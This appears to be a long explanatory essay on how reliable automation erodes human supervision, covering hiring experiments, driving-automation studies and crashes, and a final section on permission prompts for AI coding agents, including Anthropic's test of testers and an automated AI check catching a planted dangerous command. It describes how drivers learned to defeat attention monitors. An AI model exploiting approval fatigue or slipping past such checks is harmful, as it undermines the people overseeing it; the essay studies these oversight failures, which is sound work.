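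The same formula produces a complacency valley if pay stays fixed. At $50 per correct output, the worker checks everything when the AI errs 2% of the time, and no errors get through. If the AI's error rate falls to 1%, the worker puts in half the effort, so 0.5% of outputs are now wrong. The result gets better again as the AI improves further. At an error rate of 0.1%, the worker hardly checks at all, but fewer than 0.1% of outputs are wrong.

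An employer who cannot change the pay scheme could therefore reasonably prefer the 98% AI to the 99% one. Wharton's *When Better AI Makes Oversight Harder*, a summary of Bastani and Cachon's research, says a rational leader could choose a less reliable AI, limit or delay the use of advanced AI, or rely on it entirely and accept occasional failures. The summary also recommends AI that is predictably strong at some tasks and weak at others, so that people know where to check. In the model, this raises *p* for the outputs the worker is asked to review, even if the AI is no less reliable overall.

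The steep rise in the price of checking depends on two assumptions. The first is that the employer can see only results. If software can record whether a reviewer opened the relevant file, the employer can pay for some of the effort directly, although opening a file doesn't prove that the reviewer thought about it. The second is that pay cannot go below zero. In the example with a 1% error rate, a $50 fine for each wrong output would motivate the worker as much as a $50 payment for each correct one, and a worker who made half the effort would lose only 25 cents per output on average. Few employees would agree to such fines, but the risk of injury is a similar penalty for a driver. The paradox therefore applies better to hired reviewers than to drivers.

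Yin and colleagues propose that the employer plant errors and pay a bonus for finding them. If the employer plants an error in 5% of outputs and pays $10 for each one the worker corrects, the worker in the example makes half the effort, however reliable the AI is. The bonuses cost an average of 25 cents per output. This works only if the worker cannot tell the planted errors from real ones.

Motivation does not help a supervisor who has lost the skill to recognise a failure. *The Institutional Window* (2026) describes a "reliability paradox" in which a more reliable AI also makes skills harder to maintain. In its model, people gain skill by working on cases where the AI fails, and lose it on cases they leave to the AI. To keep their skill constant, they must work on a share of cases equal to

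*h* = *γ*/(*φπ* + *γ*),

where *π* is the AI's failure rate, *φ* is the speed of learning and *γ* is the speed of forgetting. If learning and forgetting are equally fast, people must work on 91% of cases when the AI fails 10% of the time, and 99% when it fails 1% of the time. At that point the AI saves almost no work.

These figures assume that people learn nothing from cases the AI gets right. *The Institutional Window* shows that the paradox holds unless people learn as much from checking a correct output as from diagnosing a failure, though the effect can be very small. If they learn half as much from a correct output, the required share rises only from about 65% to 66%. A radiologist presumably learns something from reading a healthy scan, so the more extreme figures are a poor guide to how much practice people need.

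### Recruiters with better and worse AI

People most often cite a hiring experiment for the claim that better AI can give worse results. The paper reporting it, Dell'Acqua's *Falling Asleep at the Wheel*, begins with a mathematical model of a recruiter who receives an AI's assessment of a candidate. The recruiter can accept the assessment or spend effort to find the right answer, which is worthwhile only if the assessment leaves enough doubt. The recruiter is always right when the AI is useless, because they always investigate, and when it is perfect, because they never need to. Between these extremes, the recruiter sometimes accepts a wrong assessment, so accuracy first falls and then rises as the AI improves.

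The valley in this model depends on the assumption that a supervisor who makes an effort always finds the right answer. Dell'Acqua argues that the basic tension would remain even if effort improved accuracy without making it perfect. But the formula for *U* implies that the further a supervisor's best effort is from perfect, the less room there is for a valley.

To test the idea, Dell'Acqua hired 181 professional recruiters through an online freelance platform. Each reviewed 44 applications for a software engineering job and decided whom to interview based only on mathematical ability. Dell'Acqua had built the applications from an international survey of adult skills, which included the candidates' mathematics results, so each decision had a right answer. The recruiters received their normal hourly rate, plus a bonus of up to $20 for accuracy.

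Dell'Acqua randomly assigned the recruiters to work with no AI, an AI that was right about 75% of the time, one that was right about 85% of the time, or a "perfect" one that gave the right answers. The two imperfect AIs came from an earlier study in which about 400 software engineers had built programs to predict mathematical ability from the same survey. Recruiters knew roughly how accurate their AI was. They judged four applications alone and eight with the AI's help, learning after each whether they had been right. The main results come from the last 32 applications, which they judged without feedback, and exclude 19 recruiters who failed an attention check.

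The estimates below adjust for differences between the recruiters. The score out of 10 combines each decision with the recruiter's stated confidence in it, so a confident right answer scores more than a hesitant one.

| AI's accuracy | Followed the AI | Correct decisions | Score out of 10 | Seconds per application |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | – | 72% | 7.1 | 20 |
| About 75% | 53% | 75% | 7.4 | 30 |
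| About 85% | 74% | 74% | 7.2 | 19 |
| Perfect | 85% | 85% | 7.8 | 19 |

The evidence that people put in less effort with the better AI is fairly strong. Recruiters with the 75% AI spent over 50% longer on each application than those with the 85% AI, a difference that is very unlikely to be due to chance. They also followed its recommendations less often. However, it is unclear whether they opened more sections of the applications, Dell'Acqua's other measure of effort.

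The evidence that the better AI led to worse decisions is much weaker. The two groups differed by one percentage point in correct decisions, and a difference at least that large would arise by chance about half the time if the AIs were equally helpful. Recruiters with the weaker AI did better on the score that includes confidence, but the difference was of borderline significance, with a *p*-value of 0.05 or 0.06 depending on the statistical controls. Dell'Acqua had registered both measures in advance. The higher score may mean that recruiters with the weaker AI were more confident when they were right, rather than right more often.

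The averages also give a rough estimate of how many of the AI's errors the recruiters corrected. In a yes-or-no decision, whenever the recruiter and the AI disagree, exactly one of them is right. Recruiters disagreed with the 75% AI on about 47 applications in every 100. Their overall accuracy was about the same as the AI's, so they must have been right in about half of these disagreements. They therefore corrected about 23 or 24 of its 25 errors, but also overruled about 23 correct recommendations. By the same estimate, recruiters using the 85% AI corrected about 8 of its 15 errors and overruled about 18 correct recommendations.

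By this estimate, the more reliable AI had a higher uncorrected failure rate, about 7% compared with 1% or 2%. But recruiters with the weaker AI changed so many more of its correct recommendations to wrong ones that the two groups performed equally well overall. The simple formula for *U* leaves out these added errors, which matter whenever supervisors can turn a right answer into a wrong one. The estimate also does not show that attention caused the difference in correction, because the two AIs made different errors and the weaker one's may have been easier to spot.

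Recruiters with the perfect AI also made the results worse. They had been told it was right more than 99% of the time, yet they overruled about 15% of its recommendations and were wrong each time. The most experienced recruiters did worse than the others with this AI but better with the 75% accurate one, apparently because they trusted their own judgement more in both cases.

Collins (2024), in *Human-AI collaboration*, points out that the simplest way to get 85% accuracy would have been to use the better AI without the recruiters. Recruiters using that AI were right 74% of the time. Without AI they were right 72% of the time, which is worse than either AI alone, so they were far from the ideal supervisor in Dell'Acqua's model. Keeping them attentive could not have helped much unless they also got better at knowing when to overrule the AI.

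Collins also doubts that the difference in the AIs' accuracy caused the difference in behaviour. The instructions described the 85% AI as performing "very well" with "a few mistakes", and the 75% AI as performing "well" with "some mistakes". These words may have influenced recruiters more than the percentages did. If so, an employer could keep the better AI and describe it less enthusiastically. Collins expects the effect on time and effort to be easier to replicate than the effect on accuracy.

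Popular accounts have overstated the result. In a passage Collins quotes from *Co-Intelligence*, Ethan Mollick writes that recruiters with high-quality AI made worse decisions than those with no AI. Dell'Acqua's estimates show them doing slightly better than recruiters without AI, though the difference was not statistically significant.

### When automation does more of the task

A larger body of research varies the degree of automation, meaning how much of a task the system does, instead of how often the system is right. A system that recommends a route has a lower degree of automation than one that also steers, even if both make the same number of mistakes. In 1995 Mica Endsley and Esin Kiris gave people an expert system to help with a navigation task. After the system failed, people who had relied on it took longer to make decisions and understood the situation less well. They lost less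 understanding when they had kept more control over the decisions.

In 2014 Linda Onnasch, Christopher Wickens and colleagues combined 18 experiments of this kind in a meta-analysis. They ranked the conditions in each experiment by degree of automation and by performance, then calculated the correlation between the two rankings, which can range from −1 to 1. More automation went with better performance while the automation worked (0.51), but with worse performance when it failed and people had to do the task by hand (−0.34). Researchers call this pattern the lumberjack effect, after the saying that the taller a tree is, the harder it falls.

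The drop after a breakdown was much steeper in the six experiments where automation went from analysing information to choosing what to do, with a correlation of −0.90. People who still choose the action themselves probably have to keep track of what is going on, whereas those who are given a decision do not. But this comes from only six experiments, and the ranking method shows the direction of an effect better than its size.

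More automation can still be better overall despite the lumberjack effect. Suppose a higher degree of automation saves $10 in every routine hour but adds $5,000 to the cost of each failure. It is worth having if failures are more than 500 hours apart on average. If the extra automation is also more reliable, failures become rarer and the case for it gets stronger, unless people's handling of failures deteriorates even faster. The meta-analysis shows both the routine benefit and the harm when automation fails, but not which is larger in any particular job.

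Greg Jamieson, who had earlier tracked where people looked in the flight simulation, and Gyrd Skraaning questioned whether the effect occurs at all in complex workplaces. Most of the experiments in the meta-analysis had used students. For *The Absence of Degree of Automation Trade-Offs in Complex Work Settings* (2019), they had licensed operating crews work through realistic procedures in a full-scale simulator of a nuclear power plant, with different degrees of computer support. With more automation, the crews were no worse at handling failures and were more aware of the situation, but their workload did not fall.

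Wickens, Onnasch and colleagues replied in 2020, in *Absence of DOA Effect But No Proper Test of the Lumberjack Effect*, that the study had not tested their claim. Their most serious objection is that the automation, a computer system that helped crews with their procedures, kept working when a valve in the plant failed. One would expect better support to help people deal with a broken valve, so the study reveals little about what they would do if the support itself broke down or gave bad advice.

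They also objected to the measure of awareness, which tested whether operators knew which readings were important, not whether they knew the current values. An operator can know that a valve matters without knowing whether it is open. The study did not measure routine performance, so it could not compare the benefits of automation with its drawbacks. With only eight crews in each condition, it might also have missed a real effect on how crews handled failures. The crews' own ratings did suggest that they felt more out of the loop with more automation.

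In *The Harder They Fall* (2020), Jamieson and Skraaning stood by their conclusion and continued to warn designers that there was little evidence for the lumberjack effect in complex work. Wickens and colleagues, on the other side of the dispute, also consider it an open question whether the effect extends to complex systems in real workplaces. The automation in the simulator never failed, so the experiment is weak evidence against the effect. It does show that more automation need not leave trained crews less aware of what matters in a plant.

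Generative AI is even further from the conditions in which psychologists established the effect. *GenAI as complete cognitive automation for untrained users at population scale* (2026) points out that these systems gather information, analyse it, choose a response and specify the action all at once. They are therefore past the point where the meta-analysis found the steepest losses. But the earlier research involved trained operators doing a limited set of tasks, while anyone can use generative AI for almost anything. An untrained user may have had no skill at the task to lose, and may not be able to catch the system's failures however closely they look. In that case, a more reliable system would be safer for them even if it made them pay less attention.

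## What drivers do when the car mostly drives itself

Drivers use partial automation on a far larger scale than any laboratory could test. A survey covering nine large carmakers, but not Tesla, found that 54% of their 2023-model vehicles could steer themselves along a lane and control their own speed. The survey is cited in *Fatal Crashes Between Vehicles Operating in Hands-Free Partial Automation Mode* (2026), by the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates serious transport accidents in the US.

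Researchers have to piece the evidence together from recordings of a few dozen drivers, simulator experiments, crash investigations and accident statistics, because it would be unethical to give people cars that fail at different rates and count the crashes.

### A month with a self-steering car

The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body funded by US insurers, has lent people partly automated cars for about a month and recorded what the drivers did. Its *Drivers quickly learn to skirt limits set by partial automation systems* (2024) describes two of these studies, both run with the AgeLab at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology.

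In one study, 29 people drove a 2017 Volvo S90 for four weeks. Its Pilot Assist system steers and controls speed but requires drivers to keep their hands on the wheel. The researchers recorded how often drivers ate, groomed themselves, used electronics or did anything else that occupied their eyes and hands, and compared motorway driving with and without Pilot Assist. Drivers did these things more often with the system on, whether they used it a lot or hardly at all.

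The study ran for three years, during which Volvo improved the steering and then the attention reminders, so the researchers split the drivers into three groups by software version. The two earlier groups were more distracted in the second half of the month than in the first. The last group, which had both updates, was about equally distracted in both halves, but the level was very high, at more than 30% of the time they used the system. The researchers could not say whether the software caused the differences between the groups, because they had also started recruiting only people who drove a lot on motorways.

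An earlier IIHS study of Pilot Assist found a steeper change. According to IIHS's *Drivers let their focus slip as they get used to partial automation*, drivers were more than twice as likely to seem disengaged after a month with the system as at the start. By then they were also over 12 times as likely to let go of the wheel completely as when driving manually.

The other study in the 2024 release followed 14 people who had never used partial automation as they drove a 2020 Tesla Model 3 for a month. They drove a little over 12,000 miles (about 19,000 km) with Autopilot on. At the time, Autopilot monitored attention only by detecting whether the driver was applying a slight turning force to the steering wheel. If it detected no force for a while, it showed a reminder, then escalated to louder alarms, and finally slowed the car to a stop and locked the driver out of the system for the rest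 of the trip.

The drivers triggered 3,858 warnings, or about one every five kilometres. Around half came while the driver had at least one hand on the wheel but wasn't moving it enough. Drivers usually responded within about three seconds, and only 72 warnings escalated. Sixteen of those ended in a lockout, 12 of them involving the same driver.

Between the first week and the fourth, the rate of first reminders rose by 26% while the rate of escalations fell by 64%. Around the time of the warnings, drivers increasingly looked away from the road, did other things and had both hands off the wheel. They had learned how long they could ignore the car's warnings and how to silence them. Anyone tracking only escalations would have wrongly concluded that the drivers were becoming more attentive. IIHS researchers concluded that the reminders were very effective at changing behaviour, but that the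 change didn't necessarily mean more attentive driving.

These studies used small groups of volunteers, and drivers chose when to switch the system on. Someone who wants to eat a sandwich may turn on Pilot Assist first, so distraction may be partly a reason for using the system as well as a result of it. This less easily explains why distraction rose over the month, unless drivers also learned to save such activities for when the system was on. Other on-road studies that the NTSB reviewed, including a 2025 study by Ian Reagan and colleagues, also found that drivers used phones and screens more with partial automation than in manual driving, and some found longer glances away from the road.

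These findings fit the flight-simulator result that people neglect a machine when they have something else to do. They are weaker evidence about the effect of reliability, because each person drove one kind of car and the researchers did not measure how often it failed. Attention fell as people gained experience with a system that mostly worked, but the studies do not show whether it would have fallen further with a more reliable one.

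### From looking up to taking over

Drivers have to do more than look at the road to prevent a crash. A driver who sees a barrier at roadworks must also realize that the car is heading for it, check whether the next lane is free, and then brake or steer. A driver who looks up too late to do this can't prevent the crash any more than one who never looks up.

In a 2019 meta-analysis of 129 studies, Bo Zhang, Joost de Winter and colleagues found that drivers needed about 2.7 seconds on average to take back control. Most of the studies used simulators and measured the time from a warning, or from when the hazard appeared, to the driver's first action. Drivers took longer if they were holding a device or doing something that needed their eyes. They were faster when the situation was urgent, when the warning included sound or vibration, and when they had practised a takeover in the same experiment.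 Drivers under no time pressure can be far slower. In a 2017 simulator study by Alexander Eriksson and Neville Stanton, they took between 1.9 and 25.7 seconds to resume control in non-critical situations.

At 120 km/h, a car travels 33 metres every second, or about 90 metres in the 2.7 seconds before the driver begins to act. If the brakes take a fifth of a second to build up and then slow the car as hard as a dry road allows, the car needs about another 63 metres to stop. An average driver therefore needs about 150 metres, or four and a half seconds' warning, to avoid hitting a stationary object by braking alone. Swerving can take less room, provided the driver knows what is in the next lane.

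An average also obscures the slower drivers, who are the most likely to crash. Simulator participants know that researchers are watching and that something will probably happen, which should make them react faster than someone an hour into a dull journey.

Short glances away from the road can be dangerous too. The NTSB describes a simulator experiment in which William Horrey and Christopher Wickens had people drive manually while doing a task inside the car. Occasionally, a hazard appeared about 2.5 seconds ahead just as the driver looked back at the road. After glances of less than 1.1 seconds, people responded in an average of 1.5 seconds and never crashed. After glances of more than 1.6 seconds, they took 2 seconds and crashed more often.

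A quick look at the road may not be enough either. In laboratory tests with clips of road scenes, people can spot an obvious hazard in less than half a second when half the clips contain one. But Anna Kosovicheva, Jeremy Wolfe and Benjamin Wolfe found in 2022 that people missed 57% of hazards when only 1% of clips contained one. This is the low-prevalence effect again, and it matters most for a driver who checks the road in brief glimpses.

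### Tempe, 2018

On the night of 18 March 2018, a Volvo that Uber had fitted with an experimental self-driving system killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. Uber meant the system to eventually drive without help, but during tests it employed an operator to sit behind the wheel and intervene if needed. The National Transportation Safety Board published its final report in 2019.

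The system detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before impact, when the car was roughly 100 metres away. Its classification of her changed between vehicle, unknown object and bicycle, and with each change it discarded the record of where she had been, so it could not predict that she was walking into the car's path. It recognised that a collision was imminent only 1.2 seconds before impact. Uber's engineers had programmed it to wait one second at this point so that false alarms would not cause violent braking, and they relied on the operator to act in the meantime. The alert to the operator sounded 0.2 seconds before impact, when the car was travelling at 39 mph (63 km/h) and was about 3.5 metres from Herzberg.

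The operator had been looking down at a phone streaming a television show. She looked up about a second before the impact and took hold of the steering wheel about 0.02 seconds before it. She had spent about a third of the trip looking away from the road. A camera inside the car recorded this, but nothing in the car warned her, and Uber supervisors seldom reviewed the recordings. Uber had also cut the crew from two operators to one the previous autumn, and it disabled Volvo's automatic braking whenever its own system was driving.

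The investigators said the probable cause was the operator's failure to monitor the road and the system because her phone distracted her throughout the trip. They said Uber contributed through poor risk assessment, weak oversight of operators and a lack of measures against automation complacency. They also cited Herzberg's crossing outside a crosswalk while impaired by drugs and Arizona's insufficient oversight of testing as contributing factors. They thought an attentive operator would probably have had time to avoid the crash or reduce its severity.

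This case fits the Arbital story less well than it first appears to, because the operator was a professional whose only job was to watch, and the car was not very reliable. The New York Times reported soon after the crash that Uber's cars were struggling to meet a target of 13 miles between interventions in Arizona. According to the 99% car argument, such frequent interventions should have kept her alert. Many of them were probably minor, and operators drove the same routes repeatedly, so she may have had good reason to expect no trouble on that stretch of road. Still, her inattention is a reminder that low reliability doesn't guarantee a watchful supervisor.

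### San Antonio and Philadelphia, 2024

Six years later, two Ford Mustang Mach-E cars hit stationary vehicles within nine days of each other, killing three people. Both drivers were using BlueCruise, a level 2 system that lets drivers take their hands off the wheel on certain motorways. The San Antonio crash is more useful to study because police found no signs that the Ford driver was intoxicated. He had bought the car new and driven it more than 11,000 miles.

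At 9:48 pm on 24 February 2024, a driver was travelling at 74.7 mph (120 km/h) in the middle lane of a lit, dry and almost empty motorway in Texas. A Honda had stopped in the same lane. The road was straight for 1,300 feet (about 400 metres) before the Honda, so he had around 12 seconds to see it. A little earlier, another driver had come up behind the Honda and changed lanes in time. Her car had no cruise control, so she was controlling her speed herself.

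The Ford recorded where its driver was looking. The distances below follow from its nearly constant speed.

| Seconds before impact | Metres from the Honda | What the driver did |
|---|---|---|
| 29 | 970 | Received an alert for looking away from the road |
| 8 | 270 | Received another alert |
| 5.0 to 3.6 | 167 to 120 | Looked at the central screen |
| 3.6 to 3.2 | 120 to 107 | Looked at the road |
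| 3.2 to 1.6 | 107 to 53 | Looked at the central screen |
| 1.6 to 1.2 | 53 to 40 | Looked at the road |
| 1.2 to 0.2 | 40 to 7 | Looked at the central screen |
| 0.2 to 0 | 7 to 0 | Looked at the road |

In the last five seconds before the crash, the driver looked at the road for a total of one second, and never for longer than 0.4 seconds at a time. The NTSB estimates that he looked away for 14 to 20 of the last 30 seconds. He was following directions on the screen to a charging station. Neither he nor the car braked or steered. He told police that he "saw a black thing, and that's about all", and later told Ford that he had definitely been paying attention to the road. He may well have believed this, since he had looked at the road three times in the last five seconds.

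The alert eight seconds before impact came when the car had 270 metres left, well over the 150 or so that an average driver would need to take over and stop. It prompted him to look at the road but did not warn him of an obstacle. If he had looked up and kept watching, he would probably have had time to stop. His first recorded glance at the road came with 120 metres left, when a driver with an average takeover time could no longer have stopped and would have had to swerve.

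BlueCruise tracks the driver's eyes with a camera on the steering column. It issued an alert only after the driver had looked away for five seconds, and a forward glance of 0.2 seconds reset the timer. A driver could therefore look away for 4.9 seconds, glance up for 0.2 and keep repeating this without an alert, while watching the road 4% of the time. In the last five seconds before the San Antonio crash, the system rated the driver as attentive, with medium to high confidence.

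The car's cruise control is also designed to ignore stationary vehicles above 65 mph (105 km/h). Ford chose this because sensors can mistake a distant sign or bridge for a stopped car, and braking hard for no reason is dangerous. The owner's manual did not mention this limitation. Automatic emergency braking, a separate system, was switched on, but it required a high level of certainty before acting. Ford told investigators that it would not expect braking systems of that generation to react to a stationary vehicle at night and at such a speed.

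Because real hazards are rare, engineers at Ford and Uber set a high threshold for the car to act, much as a radiologist may when cancers are rare. A high threshold also makes the ride smoother and more pleasant, and gives the driver fewer reasons to doubt the car. Designers can justify the hazards the car misses on the grounds that the driver is meant to catch them. But the rarity of hazards raises the driver's threshold too, so the car and the driver are weakest against the same event.

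According to the NTSB, the probable cause was that the driver relied too much on the automation, became distracted, probably by the navigation display, and failed to respond. The car's inability to detect the Honda contributed, as did the Honda's position. The Honda's driver, who died, had a blood alcohol level about four times the legal limit in Texas, which may be why he had stopped there.

On 3 March 2024, a 23-year-old driver in Philadelphia hit two stationary cars at 72 mph in a 45 mph work zone, killing their drivers. Investigators estimated her blood alcohol at roughly twice the legal limit. BlueCruise recorded her as looking ahead throughout the last five seconds, but a photograph its camera took two seconds before impact shows her holding what looks like a phone near the top of the steering wheel.

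Investigators asked another driver to sit in the same position in another Mach-E and look at a phone held there. The system consistently recorded him as looking through the windscreen. The driver in Philadelphia had received an alert for looking away 26 seconds before the crash, so she may have found the one place where she could use a phone without getting more alerts. Her car requested a collision warning no more than 0.2 seconds before impact, when it was about six metres away.

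The NTSB attributed that crash to alcohol, possibly made worse by cannabis, and to distraction and overreliance on the automation, with speed as a contributing factor. The automation's role is hard to judge, because a drunk driver speeding through a work zone at three in the morning might have crashed in any car.

### Whether partial automation changes the crash rate

A crash investigation can show how a failure happened, but researchers have to compare crash rates to learn how many crashes the same system prevented, for example by keeping a drowsy driver in lane.

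The NTSB relies mainly on a 2024 study by Jessica Cicchino of IIHS. She compared Nissan and BMW cars that had partial automation with the same or similar models that had only crash-avoidance features, such as automatic emergency braking, and controlled for factors such as headlight quality. The cars with partial automation did not have lower crash rates, although automatic emergency braking does reduce crashes. IIHS concluded that partial automation is mainly a convenience.

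This is the fairest comparison available, but it has limits. The cars dated from 2013 to 2019, and their systems were much less capable than current ones. The study also compared cars by which systems they had, not by whether drivers used them. If people use a system for a tenth of their driving and it raises their crash rate by 30% during that time, their overall rate rises by only 3%, which could easily go unnoticed. A 30% reduction would be equally hard to detect. The result is therefore compatible with partial automation making some driving moderately safer or moderately more dangerous.

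#### How manufacturers' figures mislead

For the third quarter of 2024, Tesla reported one crash for every 7.08 million miles driven with Autopilot, one for every 1.29 million miles in Teslas driven without it, and one for about every 670,000 miles in the US as a whole. The national figure is not directly comparable with Tesla's, because Tesla counts crashes in which an airbag or other active restraint deployed, while the national figure covers crashes reported to the police, many of them too minor to set off an airbag. Tesla attributes a crash to Autopilot if the system was on at any time in the five seconds before it.

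Even if everyone counted crashes the same way, manual and automated driving would still involve different mixes of roads. Suppose there is one crash for every four million kilometres on motorways and one for every million kilometres on other roads, and that partial automation changes neither rate. If people use it only on motorways, and do 80% of their manual driving on other roads, their manual crash rate will be 3.4 times their rate with automation. If using automation raised the crash rate on motorways by 50%, the manual rate would still be more than twice the rate with automation.

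Noah Goodall of the Virginia Transportation Research Council tried to correct for this in a 2023 paper. In Tesla's figures at the time, cars using Autopilot crashed 43% less often than Teslas using only their active safety features. Once he adjusted for Autopilot's larger share of motorway driving, the difference shrank to 10%. He could not compare Teslas directly with other cars because Tesla's definition of a crash was not clear enough. But he estimated that adjusting for drivers' ages would raise Tesla's reported crash rates by 11%, since its owners were less likely than average to be in the most crash-prone age groups.

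Drivers also tend to take over when conditions get difficult, so the hardest kilometres are counted as manual driving. So is any crash that happens more than five seconds after the handover, even though a driver who is out of the loop may take longer than that to recover full control.

#### How crash counts mislead

Critics of Tesla sometimes make the opposite mistake and count crashes without accounting for how far the cars drove. Since 2021, the US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) has required carmakers to report serious crashes in which a level 2 system was in use within 30 seconds of the impact. By December 2025, Tesla had reported 2,439 of these crashes, about 85% of the total, and Ford had reported 35.

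Much of that gap reflects how carmakers find out about crashes, since a carmaker that looks harder for them will appear more dangerous. Tesla's cars transmit crash data automatically, and 83% of its reports came from that data. Ford's system does not transmit whether the airbags deployed. Ford learned of the San Antonio crash two weeks later from the driver's post on an internet forum, and of the Philadelphia crash after a month, when investigators called. The NTSB concluded that the database probably misses many crashes.

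*Tesla Autopilot or FSD engaged in three more fatal crashes* (Hill and Parkinson, November 2026) reported further deaths in these federal records, large parts of which are redacted. Such reports establish that a system was on, but not that it caused the crash or that the driver was inattentive. For instance, the driver of a Tesla that hit a house in Texas and killed a 76-year-old woman had overridden Autopilot by fully pressing the accelerator, according to Law360's *Tesla Driver 'Overrode' Autopilot In Fatal Crash, NTSB Says*.

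The crash statistics therefore neither confirm a complacency valley nor rule one out. Drivers clearly pay less attention with partial automation, yet the better of the two kinds of comparison finds no clear change in crashes. Perhaps the system's steadier driving makes up for the failures that drivers miss. Drivers may also choose fairly safe moments to look away, as some research cited by the NTSB suggests, which would put them closer to Moray's well-calibrated supervisor than the videos imply. To find a valley, researchers would need crash rates for successive, increasingly reliable versions of one system, on similar roads and with similar drivers.

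### What US regulators are asking Tesla

NHTSA's inquiries into Tesla have moved from whether drivers pay attention to whether the car gives them a fair chance to step in. In December 2023, after a long investigation of crashes involving Autopilot, Tesla recalled about two million cars in the US to strengthen Autopilot's checks on drivers. In April 2024, NHTSA opened an inquiry into whether the fix was adequate.

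The more recent investigations concern Full Self-Driving (Supervised), or FSD, which also handles city streets. Despite its name, it is a level 2 system. In March 2026, the news site Electrek counted three federal investigations of it. One covers 58 incidents in which cars broke traffic laws, such as by running red lights or crossing into oncoming lanes. Another concerns how Tesla reports crashes.

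Tesla's FSD relies entirely on cameras, which can be blinded by sun glare, fog or dust. Its software is supposed to detect this and warn the driver. NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026) lists nine crashes, one of them fatal, in which the system failed to do so or gave a warning only immediately before impact. In the crashes the agency reviewed, FSD also lost track of a vehicle ahead or never detected it. Tesla has since developed an update, but by its own analysis this might have affected only three of the nine crashes.

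On 18 March 2026, NHTSA upgraded the inquiry to an engineering analysis, normally the last step before it either closes a case or seeks a recall. Electrek reported that this stage usually takes up to 18 months. The analysis covers 3.2 million vehicles, according to Jalopnik's *NHTSA Steps Up Investigation Into Tesla FSD In Low Visibility Conditions*.

Glare or fog that blinds the cameras also makes it harder for the driver to see, so the system can become less reliable just as the driver becomes less able to detect problems. A driver who has watched FSD handle hundreds of ordinary trips also can't tell from the car's movement that its cameras are blinded. NHTSA wrote in *Information Request ID EA26002-01* (2026), a July letter to Tesla, that the drivers in the nine crashes may not have known that conditions had impaired the system or that they were responsible for stepping in.

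Tesla has relaxed some of its requirements for drivers. Since 2024, FSD has let drivers take their hands off the wheel if a cabin camera detects that their eyes are on the road. The camera should be harder to fool than the steering-wheel sensor in the IIHS study. But in December 2025, Elon Musk said that the latest version would let drivers text, depending on the surrounding traffic. Texting while driving is illegal in almost every US state, and a driver reading a message cannot do the monitoring that a level 2 system requires.

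Two files that NHTSA opened in the autumn of 2026, *Tesla Cybercab FMVSS Certification* and *Exceeds posted speed limits in active school zones*, concern Tesla's robotaxis, which are designed to work without a supervising driver.

In its July letter, NHTSA also asks Tesla for figures that outside researchers have lacked. Tesla must report its cars' monthly mileage since July 2024, separately for FSD, Autopilot and manual driving, and the software version running in every low-visibility crash. NHTSA could use these figures to check whether such crashes became more or less frequent per kilometre as the software improved. It would still have to allow for differences in roads and weather, because the requested mileage is broken down only by driving mode and car model.

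## Approval requests from AI agents

AI coding agents, which write and run software on a person's computer, can ask for permission dozens of times in a single task. These requests tell the person supervising the agent when a decision is needed, whereas partly automated cars often fail without warning the driver. But when nearly every request is harmless, people tend to approve the harmful ones too.

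### How permission prompts work

Suppose a programmer asks an agent to find out why a program stopped working. The language model inside the agent chooses a step, such as a command that deletes temporary files. The software around the model checks whether the command needs permission. If it does, the agent pauses and shows the command to the programmer, who can approve it, refuse it, or approve it and tell the agent not to ask about similar commands again. After an approval, the software runs the command and passes the result to the model, which chooses another step. After a refusal, the model usually looks for another way to do the task.

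*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (Zhong, Liao and colleagues, 2026) reports that an agent may repeat this cycle hundreds of times in a session. Of the six popular agents it compares, Claude Code, Gemini CLI and VS Code Copilot ask before changing a file in the user's project, while Codex, OpenCode and Cursor do not. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent–Human Interaction Problem* (Wang, Li and Tian, 2026) found that 15 of the 21 agent products it examined asked people to approve individual actions during the work.

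Permission prompts avoid some of the problems that drivers face. The agent waits for an answer, so the programmer can take a minute to think. The prompt also interrupts whatever the programmer is doing, so they don't need to stay alert for a rare signal. However, a prompt looks much the same whether the command is harmless or disastrous. Unlike a collision warning, the eightieth permission prompt of the day gives a programmer almost no reason to think that something is wrong.

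Reading a request takes time, while approving it lets the work continue and usually does no harm. Each harmless approval makes the next one easier, much as people in the flight simulations found it easier to skip a look at the gauges after skipping it before. After many routine requests, people approve new ones without much thought, a habit that developers and researchers call approval fatigue.

### A dangerous command among routine ones

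*Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (Anthropic, 2026) describes an experiment that tested how well people catch a dangerous command. Anthropic, which makes Claude Code, hired 1,053 professional testers through a research firm for a coding study. They worked in an environment built for the study, not on their own projects. They knew they were being evaluated, but not that the study was about permission prompts.

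Partway through each session, the text of one prompt changed to a clearly dangerous command. Only the text was different, so approving it did no damage. Anthropic also gave the same commands to its automated check, in which another AI model decides whether a command may run.

The testers refused the dangerous command 13.6% of the time, while the check blocked it 89% of the time. Anthropic's figures also show how far the two overlapped:

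| | Check blocked the command | Check allowed it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester refused | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

The testers caught only 6 of the 116 commands that the check missed, so using both together would have stopped 943 commands, compared with 937 for the check alone.

Testers refused about 17% of the dangerous commands that appeared early in a session, but only about 5% of those that appeared after 50 or more prompts. The check performed equally well throughout. Each tester saw only one dangerous command, so the decline comes from comparing different people. It looks like approval fatigue, but part of it may arise because testers who click through prompts quickly are more likely to reach the fiftieth.

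Testers missed about 83% of the dangerous commands even near the start of the session, so fatigue during it cannot be the main reason for the poor results. At that rate, they would have caught about 17% overall instead of 13.6%. Some testers may have already developed a habit of approving everything in earlier work with agents.

Rarity doesn't fully explain the results either. The testers missed 86% of the dangerous commands, while the searchers in the laboratory picture studies missed about 30% of rare targets. The searchers knew what they were looking for and had no other task, whereas the testers were busy coding and nobody had asked them to look out for dangerous commands.

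Developers would probably do better than 13.6% with the same commands on their own computers. The testers had none of their own files at risk, and may have assumed, correctly, that the research firm would not let them destroy anything. But these commands were clearly dangerous, and an agent's real mistakes might be harder to catch because they often look like a sensible part of the task.

Anthropic was also evaluating its own product, and it published the results to explain why it was making the automated check the default. It reported how many dangerous commands the testers and the check stopped, but not how many harmless ones they refused, so a check that blocked everything would have scored 100%. An earlier article, Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, suggests that this check did not succeed that way, since it blocked only 0.4% of harmless actions in a sample of employees'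 work. Anthropic also acknowledges in that article that the check is arguably a step backwards for people who review every action carefully, whereas the experiment compares it with ordinary reviewers.

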